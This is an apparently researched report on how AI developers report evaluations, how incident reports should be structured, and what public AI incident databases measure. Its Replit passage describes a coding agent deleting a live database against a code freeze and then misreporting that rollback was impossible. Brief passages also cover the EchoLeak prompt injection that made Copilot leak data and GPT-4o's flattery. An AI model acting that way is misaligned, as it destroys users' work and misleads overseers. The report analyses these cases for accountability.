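| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions; who or what graded them; whether graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; safeguards active; techniques used to draw out the ability |
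| Performance | 3 | Average or best score; error margin and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored, and how their test differed; or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusion; what would have disproved it; time allowed to study results before release; disagreements |

Each criterion earns 1 point if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it meets a stated minimum and 0 otherwise. Items such as the error margin are simple to check, but the criterion on what a score can show is more demanding. For full marks, the developer must state which scores would count as evidence for or against the dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the ability is absent. A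 higher score is only weak evidence that it is present, because a multiple-choice test is easier than laboratory work.

STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model. A developer could run a poor evaluation, describe it fully and get top marks. That is a sensible limit, because a full description lets outsiders see that the evaluation was poor. STREAM also counts only information in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

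The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires developers that sign its safety chapter to send the European Commission's AI Office a model report for each model that poses what EU law calls systemic risk. They have to describe the model, justify releasing it, document their evaluations with samples of inputs and outputs, and attach any reports from independent evaluators. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code may therefore give regulators more information without making public system cards more informative.

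### How much developers disclose

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the evaluations, two of the three researchers graded independently. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object before finalising the grades.

No report did well throughout. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for another test, on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. But of the 23 criteria in the overall count (STREAM has 28, some of which are alternatives to each other), 16 were partly met by at least one report and eight were fully met by at least one. Competitors had therefore already published much of the missing detail.

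None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. The developers gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no specific conditions that would have disproved their conclusions. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons. Without a sample, readers could not tell whether the questions tested knowledge of facts anyone can look up or the kind of planning an attacker would need.

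The audit has limits. Its three authors also helped write STREAM, and they applied the standard to reports published before it existed. They chose companies that already disclosed a lot, so the average company's report was probably worse. The models in those reports are now more than a year old, and current system cards may be better.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies in less depth. It scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to government contracts. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised scores by almost ten points on average. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

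The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The two editions measured different things, since only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the team made several of the others stricter. The mix of companies also changed. The four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5, while the nine that appeared in both editions averaged about 49. Some of the decline is real, since Wan and colleagues found companies that had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

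The index's findings on evaluations support Reed and colleagues. Most companies publish test results, but few give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, which under the index's rules means releasing the code and prompts. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, and such overlap undermined SWE-bench Verified. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

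### Two outside reports, marked against the list

Outside evaluators also leave out information. The table scores METR's report on Sol and ARC Prize's report on Astra against the twelve items, following STREAM's rule of counting only information in the document itself.

| Item | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Yes: whether the model could fully automate AI research | Yes: learning unfamiliar games; not proof of general intelligence |
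| Tasks | Partly: names the suite and warns of its limits | Partly: describes the games and their limits, but not how many it scored |
| Version | Partly: had two versions, without stating which produced the estimates | Partly: name and effort settings only |
| Harness | Yes | Yes: both, clearly labelled |
| Effort | No | Yes: six effort settings, with costs |
| Safeguards | Partly: had a "railfree" version | No |
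| Runs | No | No |
| Error margin | Yes, for two of three estimates | No |
| Cheating | Mostly: three ways of scoring it, but no rate | Partly: saw no attempt to break out of the sandbox |
| Human comparison | Yes: the result is in human working time | Yes: the median player who finished each level, from tests of about 500 people |
| Evaluator | Yes: access, confidentiality terms and OpenAI's right of approval | Partly: does not state who paid |
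| Missing results | Partly: mentions incidents that OpenAI shared, with little detail | Mostly: includes the weak settings |

METR's most useful disclosure is about its own independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR's informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed none of its conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, included a similar notice.

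A reader who knew only that "METR tested the model" would miss all of this. The arrangement also had benefits, because OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning and to information about internal incidents, which a fully independent tester with an ordinary account would not have had.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have three serious reasons to leave details out of a report. A detailed account of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Published questions can end up in training data and ruin the test, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Explaining how a company gets the best performance from its model may reveal methods that competitors would copy.

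Each reason explains only some of the omissions. None justifies leaving out the number of runs, the error margin or the human score, or failing to state in advance what result would have changed the developer's mind. McCaslin and colleagues consulted AI companies and biosecurity experts, removed or changed the criteria that those they consulted considered too sensitive, and found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of the remaining criteria.

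If a sample question would be dangerous to publish, the developer can black out the pathogen and the key steps. Readers can still see whether the question requires a fact or a long procedure. Releasing one question from a private test also does little to compromise the test, because the others stay secret.

If details are too sensitive to publish even in redacted form, STREAM accepts a statement from an independent body that has seen them, such as a government AI safety institute. The public then has to trust that body. The statement is worth more if the body can describe what it checked and publish its objections without the developer's permission, which METR could not do for conclusions that relied on confidential information. Companies and reviewers have not settled what reviewers may publish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report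 on a fight over how much of the independent reviews the industry is calling for will become public.

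## What an incident report has to contain

Suppose the refund agent sends a customer €4,000 instead of €40, and this time the customer spends it. The shop now has to write an incident report. A stranger should be able to learn from it which system failed, when and why it failed, and whom it hurt. The cause is usually the hardest part, because finding it depends on someone having kept records before anything went wrong.

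### From first notice to final account

The shop can only guess at the cause if it reports the error at once, but other shops with the same agent may lose money while it waits to understand what happened. The usual answer is to report in stages. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters label each report as initial, follow-up or final, and that the receiving body give the initial report a number that links the later ones to it.

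Each stage of reporting needs a different standard of proof. An initial notice needs only reasonable grounds to think something happened. For example, the shop could report that the agent refunded €4,000 on a €40 order on Tuesday, that it has switched off automatic refunds, and that it doesn't know the cause. The US crash-reporting order works this way, since it covers allegations the company has not verified.

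A follow-up report needs evidence for whatever it adds or corrects. A week later, for example, the shop might report that it has found 11 more overpayments, all made after a software update on Monday. The final report should name the cause, give the evidence for it, explain why the investigators rejected other explanations, and state whether anyone has tested the repair.

Similarly, the European Commission first asks what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the definitive root cause to the final report, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Companies may still hesitate to put an early guess in writing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that under the Commission's template for general-purpose models, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should help, though the facts in a report can still damage a company.

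### What the OECD, CSET and the Commission ask for

The OECD's common framework has 29 criteria. Perset and colleagues started with 88, drawn from two incident collections, a product-recall portal and a scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) drew up an alternative list for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They designed it for mandatory reporting, and it covers near misses as well as harm.

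The European Commission has two forms for reporting serious AI incidents. In September 2025 it released a draft form for comment with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, covering systems in sensitive uses that EU law classes as high-risk. In November it published a form for the most capable general-purpose models. The fields in that second form match the reporting commitment in the EU's code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

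| | OECD | CSET | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start and end dates | Start, end and detection dates |
| System identity | Name, version, companies involved, task, autonomy (all optional) | System card, model card, datasheet on the training data | Name, registration number, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions |
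| Cause | Kind of link between system and event (required); role of the data, the model or other systems (optional) | Technical factors; other factors | What went wrong; likely cause; root cause in the final report |
| Harm | Type and severity (required); deaths, injuries, losses (optional) | Type, plus seven severity factors | Type and severity |
| People affected | Groups such as children, workers or businesses (optional) | Numbers, uneven effects, users or non-users | Mainly users |

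Only the Commission's dates let a reader calculate how long a failure went unnoticed. If the agent began overpaying on 1 March and the shop noticed on 22 March, the three-week gap shows how long the shop's checks took to catch the error. The "end date" is less useful because the Commission does not define it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A customer may wait months for money after the software works again.

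To identify the system, the Commission's high-risk draft, *Reporting Template* (2025), has fields for serial and batch numbers. These help to trace a medical device, but a chatbot on a remote server has neither. (Sidhu and colleagues cite the general-purpose form for these fields, but the fields are in the high-risk draft.) The system cards CSET requests would give an investigator far more background, but they describe a model at release and omit the instructions and permissions the business had given it on the day of the incident. The OECD's question about autonomy comes closer to recording those permissions, because it separates agents that need a person's approval from those that act alone.

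On cause, the OECD offers six answers, and reporters can choose several:

- the system directly caused the event;
- it contributed;
- it failed to act when it should have;
- people relied on it too much or misused it;
- a developer, operator or user made a mistake;
- it worked as intended but broke the law.

These are good for sorting thousands of reports, but they only outline an explanation of a single event, because "direct cause" would fit almost any way the refund agent could overpay. The Commission's open questions allow a real explanation, but also a useless one such as "software error".

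CSET has the most detailed account of harm. Dixon and Frase's seven factors include how long the harm lasted, whether anyone can put it right, and whether people could challenge or opt out of the system's decision. With these factors, a reader could distinguish a €4,000 loss that the bank recovers the next day from one that a small shop never recovers. Dixon and Frase leave it to others to combine the factors into a rating. The OECD has a scale, from hazard to disaster, but a reporter has to choose a level without the same detail.

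An incident report form that mainly covers users can miss the people who were harmed. Dixon and Frase describe a facial recognition system that wrongly flags some shoppers as likely shoplifters, and does so more often for women and people from ethnic minorities. The system's users are the store's staff, so a form about users would leave out the shoppers.

Seven of the OECD's criteria are compulsory: title, description, link to the AI system, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. A complete report can omit the date and the name of the system. Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to report, including a bystander who doesn't know the version number, and they allow authorities to make more fields compulsory. The rule is sensible for the public but too lenient for developers, who can look up the version in seconds.

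Neither the OECD nor CSET requires an incident report to include a figure for how much the system was used, so even a perfect collection of reports would not give a failure rate. CSET's "exposed population size" counts only the people harmed, not everyone who used the system.

### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a framework for finding the causes of incidents. It borrows its approach from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain from company practices to the final mistake.

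| Kind of cause | Examples | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Bad training data or feedback; side effects of training; poor standing instructions from the developer; faults in the harness | Standing instructions, harness logs, technical documentation, history of changes |
| Contextual factors | A vague request; too much access to tools; false or malicious text in an email or web page | User's requests, outside material the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
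| Cognitive errors | Overlooking information, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, carrying out a choice wrongly | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

The written reasoning, the actions and the timestamps help with all three categories. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" as a label for visible mistakes in what an agent does, and stress that it does not imply a human-like mind. They also accept that the categories overlap. If a payment tool lets the agent pay out more than any order is worth, an investigator could blame the design or the setting, and should choose whichever description leads to a repair.

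The €4,000 refund shows what the records are for. Forty euros is 4,000 cents, so the likeliest explanation is a confusion of units, which could have happened in at least three places:

- The agent asked for 40, and the harness converted it to 4,000 before sending it to a payment service that works in euros. This is a system factor, and every shop with the same harness is at risk.
- The agent asked for 4,000 because the payment service's instructions wrongly told it to use cents. This is a contextual factor, and correcting the instructions should solve it.
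- The instructions correctly specified euros, and the agent asked for 4,000 anyway. This is a cognitive error, and the agent's reasoning may show whether it ignored the instructions or misread them.

The bank statement is the same in all three cases. An investigator needs the agent's output to tell whether the harness was at fault, and the instructions in force that day to tell the other two cases apart. If the shop kept only its payment records, the investigator can't determine which case occurred.

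Even developers with all the records can struggle to explain an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that the model had begun to flatter users. Ezell and colleagues note that the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, did harm in combination. Nobody could have formed that hypothesis without a history of the changes.

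Outsiders usually have much less information. Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email. Security researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot leak confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. From public facts, Ezell and colleagues could establish that the harness had neither caught the malicious email nor stopped the leak, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a real request or identified it as malicious and obeyed anyway. A repair for one of these faults may not fix the other.

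### Why logs disappear

Companies delete logs because storage costs money and customers want privacy. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange to have nothing stored. If the shop checks its accounts every three months and finds an overpayment that is 60 days old, a log kept for 30 days will already have been deleted.

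Investigators can try to reproduce the failure. They need the same model version, settings and tools, but the developer may have withdrawn that version. A rare mistake may also take thousands of reruns to appear. A successful rerun shows one way the failure could have happened, but the original failure may have happened differently.

A legal duty to report incidents can require less of a developer that keeps fewer records. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice under which developers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A developer that kept almost no records could reconstruct very little of that chain and might still comply with the clause.

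Keeping everything forever is also a poor solution, because a refund agent's logs contain names, addresses and complaints, and a medical or legal assistant's logs contain far more sensitive information. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little personal data as possible and replacing names with codes, but they cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from data treated this way. They also admit that their privacy principle conflicts with their principle that investigators should be able to trace every step.

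The conflict is greatest over customers' messages. A message may contain the trick that made the agent overpay, so removing it from the logs could remove the main evidence. The shop can safely remove card numbers, which rarely help explain an error.

As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep full logs for a limited period, and for longer where an agent handles money or other people's accounts. The incident report would contain a redacted version, and investigators could ask for the rest. This seems about right to me for agents that make payments. But it works only if somebody stops the scheduled deletion in time, so the initial notice should include an instruction to preserve the logs.

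### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. About nine days in, he wrote on X that the agent had deleted the app's live database during a "code freeze", when he had told it to change nothing without his permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X within days and called it unacceptable.

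Their posts contain enough information to fill in much of an incident report. In the table below, an entry is "known" if Replit confirmed it and "estimated" if it rests on Lemkin's account or the agent's messages.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | On or shortly before 18 July 2025 | Estimated |
| Detection date | By 18 July; Lemkin noticed, not Replit | Estimated |
| End date | No exact date for full recovery | Unknown |
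| Product | Replit's coding agent | Known |
| Underlying model and version | Not in Masad's statement | Unknown |
| What the system did | Deleted live data while working on the development version of the app | Known |
| Instructions in force | No changes without permission | Estimated |
| Missing safeguard | Automatic separation of the development and live databases | Known |
| Type of harm | Temporary loss of data; lost working time | Estimated |
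| Size of the loss | Records on 1,206 executives and about 1,196 companies | Estimated, from the agent's messages |
| Recovery | Lemkin restored the data with Replit's rollback feature | Estimated |
| Financial damage | Replit promised a refund; no total | Unknown |
| Harm to people in the records | None reported | Unknown |
| Contributing cause | The agent could reach the live database from development | Known |
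| Why it issued the deletion | | Unknown |
| Repairs | Separate databases; a mode for planning without changing code | Known (announced) |

The table shows how the deletion was possible but not why it happened. The deletion required access to the live database, but the agent presumably had the same access on days when it deleted nothing.

On system factors, the public record doesn't show whether the harness kept Lemkin's instruction in the model's context throughout a long session, whether it checked for destructive commands, or whether Replit had recently changed anything. To assess contextual factors, a reader would need to know what the database tool returned just before the deletion and whether the tool's instructions distinguished live data from test data. The agent's cognitive error may have been losing track of the freeze, mistaking the command for a harmless one, or recognising the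 conflict and going ahead.

The agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. When Lemkin confronted it, it replied that it had panicked after seeing empty query results, and many news reports repeated this as a confession. But a language model accused of a mistake will produce a plausible account of it, whether or not that account matches what caused the action. The agent was also wrong when it told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, and it described months of lost work on a project that was little more than a week old. Reasoning that the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

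The cause of an incident matters even when the repair works. Separating the databases should prevent a repeat whatever the agent was doing, and Replit was right to start there without waiting for a full explanation. But not every agent can be isolated this way. A refund agent has to be able to pay out real money, and if the fault was that the model loses track of a prohibition in a long session, a shop whose refund agent runs on the same model has the same problem. Masad promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened, and probably only Replit had the logs needed to write one.

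### Would a better form have helped?

Sidhu and colleagues propose five principles for incident reports. A report should be:

- iterative, with linked initial, follow-up and final versions;
- pragmatic, so that the initial version requires only what a reporter can reasonably know;
- open about uncertainty, with entries marked known, estimated or unknown;
- unambiguous, with precisely worded questions;
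- analysable, in a format that software can read and researchers can sort.

Their template puts most of this into practice. It defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal, and has separate boxes for affected users and affected non-users. It requires the model's name and version. Optional fields cover how people were using the system, how much it could do on its own, which tools it had, and what safeguards were in place. The person reporting first describes what the system did without explaining it, and gives suspected causes later, which would help keep claims such as "the agent panicked" out of the factual account.

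The template would have filled the easier gaps in the Replit case. A report from the company would have given the exact dates, the model version and probably the agent's permissions. It would also have stated the number of people affected and the cost, or said that these were unknown.

It would probably not have explained the deletion, because the form for initial and follow-up reports has a box for suspected causes but no field for logs, reasoning traces or repairs. Sidhu and colleagues cover logs in separate monitoring guidelines, which tell companies to record inputs, outputs, versions and settings in a form that reveals tampering. A company could follow the template and ignore the guidelines, and readers of its report couldn't tell that it had.

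The template also doesn't fully apply its own rule about uncertainty to causes, where it matters most. Reporters mark dates, numbers of people and costs as known, estimated or unknown. They can tick "unknown" for a cause, but if they suspect one, they can't mark whether logs confirmed it or they are guessing. A report on the Replit incident would list "model issue" whether Replit had traced the fault or only assumed it.

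Both faults are easy to fix. The form could include one field for the evidence behind each suspected cause and another for which logs exist, who holds them and when they are due to be deleted. The second field would let an investigator see what to request and how soon, without putting private data in the report.

No single person could have completed the form. Lemkin knew the dates and the damage but could not see the model version or the harness logs. Replit could see those but could not know how the lost time had affected him. Sidhu and colleagues' linked reports would let each supply a part, if the body receiving Lemkin's report could make Replit respond to it. CSET goes further and recommends an independent agency to find information missing from a first report. Dixon and Frase compare it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents without depending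 on the airline's account.

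## Public incident databases and what their counts mean

AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. Most of what the public can look up about AI failures comes from databases that volunteers, researchers and the OECD compile, mainly from news reports. The totals in these databases keep rising, but they don't measure how dangerous AI is becoming, as following one event into a database shows.

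### From two news stories to one record

A machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and the spray injured dozens of workers. According to one news report, an "automated machine" was responsible, 54 workers needed treatment, and one was in critical condition. According to another, a robot was responsible and 24 workers went to hospital. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) prints both reports beside the AI Incident Database's description of the event, which says that a robot punctured the can and 24 workers went to hospital. The description leaves out the other people treated and the worker in critical condition. Anyone who adds up injuries from the database's descriptions alone will get a lower total than someone who reads the attached articles.

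Under the rules Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026, an editor first saves an article as a "report", with its text unaltered, and searches the database for the same event. If the event already has a record, the editor adds the article to it. If not, the editor checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The editor then dates the incident by the day of the harm where possible, writes a neutral description of about 500 characters, and tags who built the system, who used it and whom it hurt. If a worker sued over the incident a year later, news of the lawsuit would go into the same record.

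Editors match new articles to existing incidents by hand. Russo and colleagues tested software that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new article, using 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. The rankings improved by 15 to 25 percentage points when the software used the full article as well as the headline. The software could save editors time, but they would still have to choose from the list.

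The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) would handle the same story with almost no human involvement. A commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day from around the world into events and passes on those that mention AI. A small language model discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger one labels each remaining article as an incident or a hazard. The event takes the most common label. If two of three articles about an event describe only a danger, the event becomes a hazard, even if the third reports an injury. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones on file and decides whether to merge them.

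The OECD's monitor keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit over the bear spray could therefore count as a second incident in the monitor, but it would not add to the count in the AI Incident Database.

### Five collections of incidents and one of vulnerabilities

| Collection | How it finds events | What it includes | Who assigns the categories |
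|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly news articles | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Editors, plus outside annotators for some incidents |
| OECD AIM | Automatic scan of world news | Harm (incidents) and plausible harm (hazards) | Language models |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources and submissions | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Curators |
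| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Copies the AI Incident Database | The same incidents | A language model |
| Agent Incident Registry | Search of 17 types of source, including security advisories and court records | Failures of AI agents, attacks on them, and demonstrations | One curator, with a second person checking |

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Sidhu and colleagues note that its definition of an incident is wider than the OECD's because it covers sudden public events that cause or could cause harm. It also covers automation that is not AI.

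The Agent Incident Registry (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these databases and the most careful about what it counts. The researchers gathered 602 candidates up to 5 September 2026 and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record needs a working source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They set aside 52 leads without such support. They also record whether anyone suffered a real consequence. Replit's deleted database counts as realised harm, while the Copilot email flaw counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The researchers work for a software company, Anaconda, and are using the registry to design security tests, which may help explain why so much of it is security research. The second reviewer could see the curator's labels, so the second review was not independent.

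The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) describes weaknesses in models and datasets rather than events. One entry describes a language model that judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 supporting reports on the public site. All 40 vulnerabilities are dated 2022 or 2023, though two of the reports are from 2025. A developer could use an entry to test a similar model, but 40 entries cover very little of what researchers have found.

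| Collection | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | September 2024 | Over 750 incidents, over 3,000 reports |
| | March 2026 | 1,366 incidents, 5,499 reports |
| | Mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents |
| | November 2026 | 1,600 incidents |
| OECD AIM | Mid-2026 | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards |
| Agent Incident Registry | September 2026 | 487 records |
| AVID | 2026 | 40 vulnerabilities, 10 reports |

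*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the September 2024 figures. Krawczyk and colleagues took the March 2026 figures from the MIT tracker. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the mid-2026 figures, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the November figure.

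The AI Incident Database holds about four reports for every incident, so treating each report as a separate harmful event overstates the total about fourfold. Comparing the OECD's total with the AI Incident Database's is also misleading. The OECD's incident count is more than six times as large, even though it leaves out near misses. The OECD's automatic collection probably finds more events, but it also counts some of them several times. The OECD's description of its monitor gives two rates for new entries, around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another.

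### One incident under four classification schemes

Annotators can sort the events in a database by the harm they did or by why they happened. The harm framework from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, sorts them by harm. It counts an event only if there is someone who suffered harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Annotators then separate tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.

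The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme classifies incidents by technical cause. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong, and mark each answer "known" or "potential". MIT has two schemes. Its causal scheme records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Its domain scheme sorts risks into seven broad areas, such as discrimination or system safety, with 24 subdivisions.

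The labels below are one plausible reading of the two warehouse stories, not the official annotations.

| Scheme | Label for the warehouse incident | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm framework | Tangible harm that occurred, to workers' health | If the machine followed a fixed routine, it may not be AI, and the event drops out |
| GMF | Goal: moving stock (potential). Technology: not stated. Failure: did not detect the can (potential) | A technical report from Amazon |
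| MIT causal | AI; unintentional; after deployment | If somebody had left the can in the machine's path, the cause could be human |
| MIT domain | System safety: lack of capability or robustness | The same finding |

CSET's label is the easiest to support because reporters can see who went to hospital. Both labels about cause depend on facts that neither story contains. Such gaps are common, which is a reason to trust totals for types of harm more than totals for types of cause.

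CSET's annotations are also slow to produce. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two people classify each incident independently, and others review their work. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the schemes on the database's site covered every incident. The MIT tracker does cover every incident, because a language model classifies them. Mylius (2025), who built the tracker, explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the model first summarises and classifies each incident, then rates the severity of each harm from the facts alone, because commentary in the articles had led to mistakes.

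The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Spot checks suggested that about 20% of its ratings were one or two points away from a human's, which is a large error on a five-point scale. The team has not yet completed a systematic validation. The ratings are good enough for finding severe incidents to read about, but a small change in average severity from one year to the next could easily be noise.

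### Why the count can rise when the failure rate does not

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harmful event and an incident database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the record, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half of the events that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database. If one filter let through three-quarters instead, the count would rise by 50% with no increase in harm.

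News coverage affects several of the filters that determine which incidents a database records. A shocking answer from an American chatbot spreads within hours, and the company may confirm it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The harm is real but dispersed, and the company may replace the model before anyone describes the pattern. The number of recorded incidents can therefore rise because journalists have become more interested in AI, or stay flat while a less publicised harm grows.

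The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that their shares of coverage follow rising, intermittent or declining patterns. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the proportion of recorded incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and manipulation grew. A category's share can fall even when its count rises. For example, if a database records 80 robustness failures and 20 frauds one year, then 100 of each a few years later, robustness failures drop from 80% to 50% of the total even though 20 more were recorded.

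The AI Incident Database's count can also change with its contributors' habits. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions it had received, or 84%. If a few of them started using a new search tool or lost interest, the count could change noticeably. Most find incidents during their ordinary reading, and only some search in other languages.

Editors' rules also affect the counts. *Lessons for Editors* reviewed more than 750 incidents and found structurally ambiguous patterns that no single rule fits. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* describes an early attempt at a solution. After two years of submissions had left a backlog of risks without a harmful event, the database created an "issues" category for them and proposed "variants" for systems that produce many similar incidents. The October 2026 rules let editors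 give a coordinated campaign one record and a notable event within it another, even if both rest on the same article. Editors can also merge two entries for the same company, which immediately changes the company's total.

Growing use also pushes the count up. The database's total slightly more than doubled between September 2024 and November 2026. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2025 and about 850 million by that December. Dividing incidents by users would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of failures the database recorded in either year.

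Composite stories, which are articles about a pattern or a warning rather than a single event, distort counts the most. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, composites had the opposite effect, because one entry can represent thousands of people. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two composite entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, accounted for almost all of that rise.

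### A way to separate harm from use

At an ICML 2026 workshop, Mengesha and colleagues proposed a method for going beyond raw incident counts. Some of them work on the AI Incident Database and the MIT tracker, which makes their frankness about incident data more convincing.

An analyst starts with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The next step is to estimate the harm and the exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. The two trends then place the problem in one of four categories:

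| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

In their main worked example, on self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all American chatbot users and estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published results on how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind to estimate a bad-response rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

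| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result is "mitigating" because each conversation became less likely to go wrong, even though the number that went wrong rose by about two-thirds. (The paper prints the last ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, but its conclusion is right.) A reader who saw only the number of bad conversations rise would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to confide in.

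The conclusion is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, "mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The improvement also comes entirely from one company's tests of its own models. The difficult conversations in those tests may be worse than typical ones, in which case the estimate of 4 million is too high. An overstatement of the same size in both years would not change the trend, but ChatGPT's share of the market fell from about 80% to 60% over the period, so its figures represent other chatbots less well in 2025 than in 2024.

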